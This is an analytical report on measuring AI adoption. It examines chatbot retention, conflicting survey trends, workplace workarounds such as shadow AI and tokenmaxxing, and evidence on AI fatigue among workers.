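*State of AI* found that, for several models, the first cohort of users stayed and later cohorts left quickly. It attributes this to new models sometimes solving a problem that no earlier model could, which leads people with that problem to build their work around the model. If so, the users most likely to stay arrive when the model is newest, the opposite of what a simple novelty effect would predict. Later cohorts may also have left sooner because they had better alternatives by then. Some users of the Chinese DeepSeek models came back after a break, so retention in a few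 cohorts rose after an initial fall.

Ordinary consumers switch as well, though trying a second chatbot seems to take little time away from the first. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent 5% less time in ChatGPT the following month. Deming, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study, notes that company records show little about people who switch between models. Surveys can cover every chatbot, but they rely on what people remember.

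### A survey that found heavy use falling

In July 2026 the publisher Future surveyed 1,008 people and found fewer heavy chatbot users than a year earlier. *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, published by TechRadar, which Future owns, reported that 14% used chatbots several times a day, a relative drop of 31% that implies about 20% the year before. Another 30% did not use them at all, a relative rise of 24% that implies about 24% the year before.

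Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 20% to 14%. TechRadar does not give the size of the earlier sample, but if it was also 1,008, the 95% margin of error for the change is about 3.3 percentage points, and the fall was about 6. The share of non-users rose by about 6 points, with a margin of just under 4. Both changes would still exceed their margins if only 500 people had answered the year before.

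The calculation assumes random samples of the same population, and the mix of respondents strongly affects the result. TechRadar notes that 21% of people who read Future's publications used AI several times a day, around double the rate among other respondents. If the 2025 sample contained more readers, that would explain some of the fall, but it could hardly explain all of it. At this year's rates, readers would have had to make up more than nine-tenths of the 2025 sample to produce a figure of 20%, and they seem to have made up between a third and a half of this year's.

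Novelty decay could plausibly explain part of the fall, because so many people in the earlier survey had only just started using generative AI. Future's *The AI Tipping Point* (2025) reported that 43% of American respondents had begun using it within the previous six months. TechRadar's *A third of people say they're now using generative AI daily* gave a similar figure, but as a share of users rather than of all respondents. By either measure, the new users were a large group, and many of them would have settled into a routine a year later.

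Daily use fell less than heavy use. In 2025, 34% of Americans and 40% of Britons in Future's survey used generative AI at least daily. In July 2026, the figure was 31%, counting people who used it "daily or almost daily". That is 3 points below the 2025 American figure, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Some heavy users may have gone from using it several times a day to once a day.

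The rise in non-users is harder to attribute to novelty wearing off, because Future's category mixes people who quit with people who never started. The share of respondents who objected to AI on principle fell by 24% in relative terms, to 10%, and the share who doubted that it was useful fell by 21%, to 14%. Future had added new answers to the list, which may have drawn people away from the old ones, but the replies don't suggest that the public is turning against AI.

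### Pew's figures point the other way

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% used chatbots, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. Pew's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) puts use of ChatGPT alone at 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026.

Pew changed its question in 2026 from "Have you ever used" to, in effect, "Do you ever use". If the change had any effect, it should have lowered the figure, because a person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. The share of ever-users therefore probably grew by more than 10 points in the last year.

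Pew has repeatedly asked people how often they think they interact with AI, using the same answer choices each time. The question covers AI of any kind, not only chatbots.

| Pew survey | Interact with AI several times a day or more |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 28% |
| February 2024 | 22% |
| August 2024 | 27% |
| June 2025 | 31% |
| February 2026 | 36% |

The figure fell 6 points between the first two rows, about as much as in Future's survey, and has since risen 14 points. People's idea of what counts as AI probably changed over those years, so neither change reflects use alone. Still, by this measure, interest had not peaked by early 2024.

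Comparing levels of use across surveys is risky, because answers about frequency depend heavily on the question. In Pew's February survey, 24% of adults said they used a chatbot at least once a day. Two weeks later, in a poll for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week, and then on how many days. Half had used one, but only 16% of those had done so on six or seven days. That is about 8% of all adults, a third of Pew's figure. People who say they use something daily may mean that they use it on most days when they need it.

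The Pew and Future surveys could both be right. Pew's interviews took place five months before Future's, so use may have risen until the spring and dipped in the summer, as AI use at work did in the Harvard tracker. The study that the Computer and Communications Industry Association announced in November found that 30% of American adults used AI daily, so any summer dip in consumer use was probably not a collapse. In another survey, reported in BetaNews' *Over a third of US adults now use AI every day*, 45% of more than 1,000 American adults said they were using AI more than they had a year earlier, and 15% said they were using it less. Novelty decay could account for a good deal of the decline among the 15%, but the larger group more than offset it.

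Pew's much larger sample and longer series are better evidence than Future's two surveys of whether AI use in the United States is rising or falling. Future's result is better evidence of how heavily early adopters use it. A fall from 20% to 14% in that group, if it lasts, would mean that about three in ten of its heaviest users had cut back or left.

How much that matters for total use depends on how many more people will start using chatbots. Pew Research Center asked the 51% of American adults who don't use chatbots how likely they were to use one in the next 12 months (*Why don't people use chatbots?*, 2026). Only 5% said very or extremely likely, 16% said somewhat likely, and 67% said unlikely. If everyone in the first two groups started, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 11 percentage points. The rise could be larger, because people often do what they told a pollster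 they wouldn't. But the United States is closer than poorer countries to the April column of the invented table, where few newcomers are left to offset a decline among existing users.

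## Workarounds, hidden use and faked use

An employee can use AI every week and still distort the figures on AI use. She might write difficult letters herself even though her company pays for an assistant, use a chatbot her employer doesn't know about, or open the assistant mainly because her manager counts how often she does. She still uses AI in each case, so she wouldn't appear in a count of people who quit.

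### Why people work around a system

A workaround departs from how a system's designers or managers intended work to be done. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) drew on about 300 articles to explain why people create them. It defines a workaround as a deliberate change to part of an existing way of working, made to get past what people see as an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle can be a broken machine, missing information, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal can be the organisation's or their own. The definition excludes mistakes and formal redesigns of the whole process.

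Alter traces workarounds to two causes, which can occur together. The first is a system that doesn't fit the task. One company's purchasing software could not issue an order for zero dollars, so when a supplier offered something free, staff entered a price of five dollars. The second is rules and incentives that conflict with the work. Social workers at a children's agency had to meet targets for closing cases, and they logged some as complete while holding them back for further review.

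Insurance call centres show both causes at once. The software would not give a price until operators filled in every field, because managers wanted complete customer records. Callers wanted the price straight away, so operators typed in made-up details. The records were complete but partly false, and anyone judging the system by how many fields staff filled in would have thought it was working well.

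Some workarounds last for years. In a factory that Alter describes, engineers set up a temporary manual procedure to get a new grinding machine running. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory used the machine every day but never got its full benefit.

Alter's definition of a workaround is broad enough to include cheating for personal gain. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that researchers had used the word so differently that they were not always studying the same behaviour. A figure for "the share of workers who work around AI" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies what those workers did.

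### Barcodes on doorjambs

Hospital medication is a well-documented case because researchers could compare the computer's records with what nurses did. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging. The computer checks both against the patient's orders and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time looks wrong.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses give out drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause.

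Nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs, supply-room walls and the scanners themselves, or wore them on their belts. Some carried scanned drugs for several patients at once. Others scanned one packet four times instead of scanning four packets, so they would miss a packet of the wrong strength. The causes were often mundane, such as wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, and nurses' reluctance to wake someone to scan a wrist. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see warnings on the screen.

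The computer recorded an override whenever a nurse documented a dose without a matching scan. The records for December 2005 gave these totals:

| | Check on the drug | Check on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Records analysed | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| No warning, or the nurse heeded it | 274,550 | 135,328 |
| Overrides with a clear reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |
| Overrides as a share of records | 10.3% | 4.2% |

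The drug overrides alone came to more than a thousand a day. Koppel and colleagues left out another 1,376 because the reasons were unclear or the nurse was only updating the chart afterwards.

The 10.3% is a poor measure of how often nurses departed from the procedure in a risky way. Some overrides were harmless. If a doctor ordered 40 milligrams and the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets, the computer might reject the barcodes even though the dose was right. And most of the 15 workarounds can happen without an override. When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on the doorjamb, the computer records a successful check even though nobody has checked the patient.

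Direct observation can give a much higher figure. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients. They saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the American one because the hospital, year and definition differ, but those differences alone would be hard pressed to explain so wide a gap.

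By the usual measures, all five hospitals had adopted the scanners and nurses used them constantly, but patients were less protected than they appeared in the records. Most office AI, by contrast, is optional for each task. An employee who finds it unhelpful can often just leave it closed, so some AI workarounds are easier to detect than a barcode on a doorjamb.

### Three forms with AI

Some employees do tasks by hand instead of using the company's AI tool. Others use AI tools their employer has not approved, or use AI only for show. The table gives the likely error in three kinds of record when they are used to measure how much real work people do with AI.

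| What the employee does | Employer's usage log | Count of licences or of firms with AI | Survey of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | About right | Too high | About right |
| Uses an unapproved tool | Too low | Too low if the firm has bought nothing | About right if people answer honestly |
| Uses AI for show | Too high | About right | Too high |

A licence count is too high in the first row because the employer pays for the tool whether or not anyone opens it. In the third row, the log correctly records that someone used the tool but overstates how much work it did. The survey can also be too low in the second row, because employees who hide their AI use from managers may hide it in a survey too, particularly one their employer runs.

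### The survey behind "eight in ten"

In April 2026, *Fortune* ran a headline claiming that 80% of white-collar workers were refusing orders to adopt AI. The figure came from a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand, and that 33% had never used AI. Lichtenberg added the two and concluded that roughly eight in ten were avoiding or rejecting AI. A week later, *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeated the 80% figure and described those workers as "still holding out".

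The 54% includes anyone who bypassed the tool at least once in a month. It counts an analyst who used the company's assistant for 60 reports and wrote one sensitive letter without it the same way as a colleague who opened the assistant once, disliked it and did everything else by hand. To measure rejection, researchers would have to ask people what share of suitable tasks they did without AI.

Adding the 54% who did a task by hand instead of using their company's AI tool to the 33% who have never used AI gives 87%, but that total is correct only if nobody belongs to both groups. In that case, everyone in the 54% has used AI and sometimes works without it, and the figures don't show that they have given it up. The groups could overlap, because a worker who has never used AI could truthfully report doing a task by hand instead of using the company's tool. If all of the 33% gave that answer,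 the total would be only 54%. If WalkMe put the question only to people who had used AI, the 54% would be a share of the remaining 67%, and the total would be about 69%.

Lichtenberg reports that WalkMe attributes the 33% to a lack of outreach, not to workers resisting AI. These workers had the least training and support of anyone in the survey.

The same survey implies that 67% of respondents had used AI at some point, so they are poor evidence of mass refusal.

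WalkMe sells software that helps companies get their staff to use the digital tools they have bought, so it benefits from a finding that employees ignore expensive tools because nobody has trained them. That interest is a reason to check the exact questions before relying on the percentages, but it doesn't make the answers false. The "eight in ten" figure comes from a mistake in adding up the results, which is unrelated to who paid for the survey.

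The 54% figure suggests that bypassing is common. Lichtenberg attributes it to fear of what will happen to jobs if AI works too well, which would make it an incentive problem. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, also points to workers who don't know how to prompt the tools and to tools that lack the information or connections they need. Only 9% of workers in the survey trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives, so some employees may be using AI only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

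A later WalkMe survey supports the simpler explanation that the tool doesn't always fit the task. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that half of 2,037 working American adults had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. Only about a quarter found that AI worked on the first try. Workers with that experience have good reason to use AI for some tasks and not others, even before counting the time spent checking its output. Better tools should reduce this kind of avoidance, but they may not help a worker who fears being replaced, and could make that fear worse.

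### Tools the employer has not approved

Employees who find their company's tools inadequate can also work around them by using better ones. Alter describes staff doing this long before chatbots, with private spreadsheets and databases that researchers call shadow systems. In one hotel chain, employees who could not send large attachments over the slow staff network secretly used the much faster guest network.

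Hidden use of AI, often called shadow AI, usually involves a personal chatbot account. Lichtenberg cites a 2025 MIT study that found employees using personal accounts for daily tasks at more than 90% of companies, often without approval. Only 40% of those companies had official subscriptions, so a forecaster who counted subscriptions would have missed AI use at most of the companies.

The 90% is a share of companies, though, and a company counts even if very few of its workers use personal accounts. If each worker had a 1% chance of using one, independently of the others, a company with 300 employees would have a 95% chance of having at least one such user. The figure is good evidence that hidden use is widespread across companies, but weak evidence of how many people do it or how much work it covers.

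Some of these workers may not know they are breaking a rule. In WalkMe's survey, 34% didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy, while 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for unapproved use. By Alter's definition, an employee who doesn't know the rule isn't working around it, but her use is still missing from the company's log.

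Executives and workers also disagreed about whether unapproved tools were necessary. While 88% of executives thought employees had adequate tools, only 21% of workers agreed. Privately, 62% of executives conceded that people overstated the risk of unapproved AI compared with the risk of not using AI at all. Managers who think so have little reason to look hard for unapproved use, which may partly explain why some firms seem unaware that their staff use AI.

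Unapproved use makes AI look less widespread at work than it is, and can make a fall in use look larger than it is. If an employer cancels its subscription and half the users move to personal accounts, the employer's log will look as if everyone stopped.

### Using AI to be seen using it

When employers measure and reward AI use, some employees will produce more of whatever the employer measures. Alter classes this as pretending to comply. In one study he cites, workers got through compulsory computer training by hitting the return key until it ended, and entered invalid data in mandatory project forms to buy time. The researcher concluded that tighter controls could lead to more false data.

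Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) describes the AI equivalent. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and suppliers often charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software, reported in April that several technology companies had internal leaderboards of token use. It defines "tokenmaxxing" as employees using as many tokens as possible under pressure from their companies to adopt AI. An engineer could climb such a leaderboard by telling an AI agent, which carries out long tasks with little human input, to rewrite the same working program five times.

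Ramp also found that monthly AI costs at its biggest-spending customers jumped by 50% or more about one month in four. Leaderboards could be one cause, but a large project would have the same effect, and Ramp's figures don't separate the two.

Even if a lot of AI use were for show, most of the recent growth in spending would still reflect real work. Businesses using Ramp spent four times as much on AI in February 2026 as a year earlier. If a quarter of the later spending was for show and none of the earlier spending was, spending on real work still tripled. The larger problem for forecasters is that use for show can end suddenly. If a finance director scrapped the leaderboard to save money, token use could plunge even though nobody had tired of AI or found it less useful.

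Pressure to display AI use extends beyond leaderboards. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that most developers feared losing their jobs if they didn't use AI. In November, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that workers felt this pressure even when AI slowed them down, and that employees were lying about how much it had helped them. Such lies matter most to forecasts of economic impact. An employee who uses AI and invents the benefit is still correctly counted as a user, but productivity estimates based on employees' reports will be too high.

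Another kind of faking may have become less common. In WalkMe's August survey, 28% of workers admitted they had pretended in a meeting to know about AI, down from 45% a year earlier. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 49% to 33%. What workers admit may not match what they do, and they may have stopped thinking of AI-written text as someone else's work.

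### Why employees hide AI from supervisors

Four days after Hale's report, Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, reported the opposite behaviour, also among people trying to keep their jobs. Both behaviours make sense if some managers reward AI use and others think less of people for it.

Experiments by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker, published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, suggest that it can be sensible for employees to hide their AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how supervisors in the experiments decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. They trusted employees who had worked without AI 68% of the time, and those who had used it 24% of the time.

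Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site *Hayadan*, reports that the researchers ran six studies, the first two with 392 and 601 participants. Five were economic games in which participants lost real money if they trusted the wrong person, so they had a reason to act on what they believed. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students.

A difference of 44 percentage points gives employees a strong motive to hide their AI use. Suppose a supervisor who hears nothing about AI assumes the employee didn't use it, and being found out destroys all trust. An employee who hides AI use would still be trusted more on average than one who admits it, as long as the chance of being found out was below about 65%. Real employees have more to lose than players in a one-round game, and a supervisor who sees good work every week may come to care less about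 how the employee did it. Supervisors may also grow suspicious of everyone once they know that hiding is common, which would reduce the benefit of hiding AI use.

In an article published by the University of Arizona, Oliver Schilke and a colleague describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had relied on AI, and liking technology reduced this effect only slightly. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers found that employees who mistrust their organisation are less open about using AI, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*

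Accounts of the Meyers experiments differ on whether an employer can remove the penalty. Tangermann writes that it persists even where employers encourage AI. According to Blizovsky, permitting AI made no difference, but explicitly encouraging it weakened the penalty enough that it was no longer statistically significant. Employees at such firms may still lose a little trust, since a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, but Blizovsky's more detailed account suggests that encouragement helps a good deal.

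Encouragement can also lead people to use AI for show, so an employer that starts promoting AI may see recorded use rise much faster than real use. In a hypothetical firm of 100 employees, 20 openly use the company's assistant and 30 secretly use personal accounts. The firm then starts praising AI use and publishing a leaderboard. Twenty-five of the secret users switch to the company's assistant, 10 people who hadn't used AI start using it for real work, and another 15 open it only to be counted. The number of recorded users rises from 20 to 70, while the number of people doing real work with AI rises from 50 to 60.

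## Fatigue from working with AI

AI fatigue is tiredness or overload from using AI tools, checking their output or keeping up with them. It may be why an employee does a task by hand even though her company pays for an AI assistant. Unlike boredom, which leads people to use a chatbot less, fatigue can affect people who are using it more than ever.

An accountant could experience all the main sources of AI fatigue in one week. She reads a long AI summary line by line, looking for invented figures. She moves between three chatbots and explains the same client to each. She spends an evening learning a new tool that replaces one she had just learned. A colleague sends her a polished report, generated by AI in a minute, that takes her two hours to correct. If she stopped using AI, she would still have to correct her colleague's reports, but the other problems would end.

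Long before chatbots, researchers studied technostress, the strain people feel at work when technology gives them too much to handle or too little control. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026) review that work and later research on "digital fatigue" from long hours at a screen and "Zoom fatigue" from video calls. They argue that none of this research covers the cycle of prompting an AI tool, reading a long answer, checking it and prompting again.

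Miranda and colleagues collected accounts from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines. They classed 310 as describing cognitive overload, including 72 students who felt mentally exhausted after checking many outputs. These counts are a poor guide to how common fatigue is, because the researchers asked in one question how frequent AI use had harmed the students' learning habits, motivation or focus. The sequence the students described is more useful. They began by using AI to save effort on simple tasks, then used it for harder ones, grew tired, found it difficult to study without AI, and kept using it.

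### Checking output and juggling tools

The best-known study of AI fatigue at work comes from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on using AI. Its *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had at some time suffered mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

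The question asked people to report both a feeling and its cause. A marketer who used AI all day during a difficult product launch has to guess whether the AI or the launch exhausted her. The phrase "at some time" also includes people who felt this fatigue for only one afternoon.

Oversight was the most tiring part of working with AI. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers with up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, but self-reported productivity dropped sharply among those with four or more. The additional tools may have overloaded them, or they may have added more because the first three didn't suit their job.

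Fatigue varied a lot by occupation. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* gives rates of 25.9% in marketing, 17.8% in engineering and 5.6% in legal and compliance work. Lawyers might be expected to have one of the higher rates because they have to check what they sign, but they may use AI less. Some of the groups were also probably small, given a sample this size spread over a dozen occupations. Workers whose teams pressed them to use AI were more tired, and those whose employers valued work-life balance were less tired even when they used AI heavily.

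Estimates of how much time this work takes lean on a survey by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work*, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The respondents spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable:

| Activity | Hours a week |
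|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Reviewing its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing its mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other clean-up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

Hinds and colleagues estimate that Glean's respondents spent 37% of their AI time making AI usable, which implies that they spent about 17 hours a week on AI in total. The Harvard tracker's figures for May and August 2026 imply that the average worker who uses generative AI spends only five to six hours of a 40-hour week on it. Glean's respondents therefore spent more time making AI usable than the average user spends on AI altogether. A third of them worked in IT, and Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards heavy adopters. If the 37% share is about right for all users, the average user spends around two hours a week making AI usable.

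The same caution applies to the 11 hours a week that Glean's respondents said AI saved them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly, while 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more. So only about one in five users reported savings near or above Glean's average.

Some of the 6.4 hours is useful. It includes checking important figures and telling the AI things it could not have known, which a manager would also do for a new assistant. People who said AI had improved both their output and its quality spent 40% of their AI time this way, compared with 33% for other users.

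Still, 43% of respondents in Australia, 33% in the United States and 30% in Britain felt worn out by AI tools. The American figure is more than twice BCG's 14%, probably because "worn out" is milder than fatigue beyond one's capacity. Half of those who could not get the information they needed through their AI tools felt worn out, compared with 18% of those who could. Glean sells tools that connect AI to a company's information, so it benefits from that comparison, although poor access to information is a plausible cause of fatigue.

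BCG and Glean seem to disagree about what tires people most. Glean found that fixing mistakes was associated with more exhaustion than reviewing output was. BCG counted monitoring, checking and correcting together as oversight, so correcting may account for much of the effect it found for oversight. If so, AI tools that make fewer mistakes should be less tiring, even for someone who still reads all their output.

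Hinds and colleagues doubt that better tools will help. Among surveyed users of four leading assistants, those who reported the largest productivity gains also admitted to the most careless use, with Claude users at 92% and ChatGPT users at 71%. But the average Claude user also used four other AI tools, and heavy users of any kind admitted to more carelessness. The difference may reflect who chooses Claude more than how a better model affects people.

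There is little evidence that keeping up with new tools tires people. Glean's respondents spent 27% of their AI time, nearly five hours a week, learning tools and building agents. Hinds and colleagues do not report how tiring this was, and some people enjoy it.

### Poor AI output from colleagues

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, which the company ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp advertises its platform for developing employees on the same page.

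Just under half of the workslop came from the recipient's peers, 18% from people who reported to the recipient, and 16% from managers, according to Fortune (2025). In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted sending it at least some of the time.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since 4,000 people losing $186 a month lose about $8.9 million a year. Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 a month per employee.

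The estimate also doesn't subtract the time that senders save. If a sender saves three hours by generating a report and a colleague loses two hours because of it, the company still saves an hour, though the colleague is unlikely to see it that way. People also sent each other careless work before AI, and the survey gives no figure for how long they spent repairing it then.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, 18.9% of the sample, also said AI had moved checking and rework onto whoever received the output. One hated getting documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, because that was the sender's job. Another said that after such an incident they would be wary of anything else from that person.

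Employees who are tired of receiving workslop, or low-quality work made with AI, cannot get relief by giving up AI themselves, because even people who have never used a chatbot can receive it every day. Receiving workslop could make those people less willing to start using AI, or push them into using it to summarise the long reports that other people's AI has written.

### Doing more because AI makes it easy

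A field study at an American technology company suggests that people also tire because AI leads them to take on more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company, which had about 200 employees, for eight months. According to heise online's *Study*, the fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, and the company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Ye visited regularly, watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

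Ye described the results in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer breaks. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background. At the time they described a sense of momentum, but looking back over a longer period, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

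Ranganathan and Ye think this can become a cycle in which people who can do more produce more, their managers come to expect it, and that expectation pushes them to take on still more. A later poll offers some support. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 46% of AI users had to handle more work after they started using it. Hubstaff, which sells software for tracking employees' time, commissioned the poll of 1,068 workers.

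Observing work over months shows how it changes better than a single questionnaire does. But the study covered one company and had no comparison group without AI, and technology firms had other reasons to push their staff in 2025. The claims about lasting harm are also weaker than some coverage implies. Rogelberg writes that the extra workload led to burnout and reduced efficiency in the long run, whereas Ye told Counts that constant switching and too little recovery "can impair judgment and increase errors". An eight-month study of work in progress supports Ye's wording better.

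In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting. These tired people were using AI more than before, which is the important point for forecasting AI use.

The four studies of AI fatigue are also not fully independent. Gabriella Kellerman worked on both the BCG study and the workslop report, and Ranganathan co-wrote Glean's report. BCG, BetterUp and Glean each sell something that would help employers with the problem they measured.

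### Most frequent users report no change in effort

Gallup's evidence is less alarming. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reported in November that frequent users were spending less time writing and searching for information than before they began using AI. Most reported no change in mental effort.

That result is consistent with BCG's. If 14% of AI users have ever had brain fry, a survey of all AI users could easily find that most feel no difference. It does contradict the idea that AI tires the average user. But an overall finding of "no change" may include some people who are working harder and others who are working less hard, and a person whose day takes the same effort as before may be getting more done in it, as Ranganathan and Ye observed. Gallup also sells advice on AI adoption, so it too has an interest in the results.

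These results suggest that a minority of users, perhaps between one in seven and two in five depending on the wording and the country, say they find AI tiring. Heavy users who run several tools are over-represented among them.

### Whether tired people give up AI

Fatigue slows the spread of AI only if tired people stop using it or cut back. Two surveys from 2026 come close to testing whether they do, but neither measured fatigue.

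*Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (Du, Chen and He, 2026) surveyed 256 schoolteachers who had used generative AI in their teaching. Teachers who were more anxious about AI had a stronger intention to stop or reduce their use (standardised coefficient 0.46). A teacher one standard deviation more anxious than a colleague who was equally satisfied with AI scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of intention. Teachers who were more satisfied with AI had a weaker intention to stop or reduce their use (−0.32). Of the three causes of anxiety that the survey covered, the AI's tendency to make things up was the strongest.

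Du and He (2026), in *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, surveyed 746 university students who practised English with AI in their own time. Frustration predicted an intention to stop or cut back (coefficient 0.36), as did dissatisfaction (0.31). The difference between the two coefficients means little, because the published questionnaire lists the same statement about frustration under both frustration and dissatisfaction. Students who found the tools complicated and too much effort were more frustrated, which is the closest either survey comes to measuring fatigue.

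An intention measured once is weak evidence of what people later do. A student who answers the questionnaire after a bad evening with a chatbot may report frustration and a plan to quit, then use the chatbot the next morning because an essay is due. It is also unclear whether the negative feelings or the intention to stop came first. A teacher whose school is about to restrict AI may expect to stop for that reason and feel uneasy about using it in the meantime. Both surveys mixed statements about stopping with statements about using AI less, a practice that Soliman and Rinta-Kahila criticised in older research. The average score in each survey was close to the midpoint of the scale, so the typical respondent had no firm plan either way.

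To find out whether tired people quit using AI, a researcher would ask the same users every month how tired AI made them and match their answers to logs of their later AI use, including on personal accounts. None of the studies described here did this. Du and colleagues recommend usage logs for future work, as do Du and He. Hinds and colleagues had a survey and records from Glean's own software, but the records were anonymous totals, which cannot show whether a worn-out respondent went on to use AI less.

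Everyone in BCG's 14% was still using AI when surveyed. The figure is therefore some evidence that people can keep using AI after a bad bout of fatigue, but it doesn't show how many stop.

### What tired workers do instead

Quitting is only one of the things a tired worker can do, and the alternatives affect a forecast in different ways.

| Response to fatigue | Number of AI users | Use per user | Quality of AI-assisted work |
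|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up AI | Falls | Depends on how much the person used it | No direct effect |
| Uses AI for fewer tasks | Same | Falls | Same or better |
| Checks output less | Same | Same number of tasks, fewer hours | Falls |
| Leaves the job | Falls only if the next job involves no AI | About the same | May fall if skilled users go |

BCG's figure allows a rough estimate of how much quitting could reduce AI use. If the 14% with brain fry all gave up AI, and they used it as much as everyone else, total use would fall by 14%. If they used it twice as much, which is possible because fatigue is common among heavy users, total use would fall by about 25%. If they halved their use instead of quitting, the falls would be about 7% and 12%. All of them quitting is a severe case, since they were still using AI at the time of the survey.

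Using AI for fewer tasks is probably more common than quitting. Hinds and colleagues describe users of an AI scheduling assistant called Leo, which booked one user's coffee meeting for 11 p.m. on a Saturday and sent another user's client three duplicate invitations. After a year, most users arranged their important meetings themselves and used Leo for the ones where a mistake would do little harm. Because they still used Leo, a count of users would not have shown this change. In the wider survey, 28% of the people who got least out of AI said they gave up and did the task themselves when it performed badly, compared with 12% of those who got most out of it. Cutting back in this way slows the spread of AI, though it removes AI from the tasks where it was helping least.

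Several findings suggest that worn-out users check AI output less. In Glean's survey, 95% of them admitted to what the report calls "botshitting", compared with 55% of other users. But that category includes using unapproved tools and blaming AI for one's own mistakes, neither of which shows that people have stopped checking. A narrower question is more informative. Among workers whose AI tools lacked the information they needed, half felt worn out. In that group, 54% sometimes handed in AI-generated work they couldn't explain, compared with 26% of workers whose tools had better information. The lack of information could cause both the tiredness and the poor work, so this does not prove that one leads to the other.

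Older research on automation makes it plausible that AI use is linked to weaker checking even without fatigue. People who supervised autopilots and industrial control rooms watched less closely when the systems worked well. Office workers who use AI have the same temptation, and tiredness gives them another reason to check less. BCG's respondents with brain fry reported making serious errors 39% more often than other AI users.

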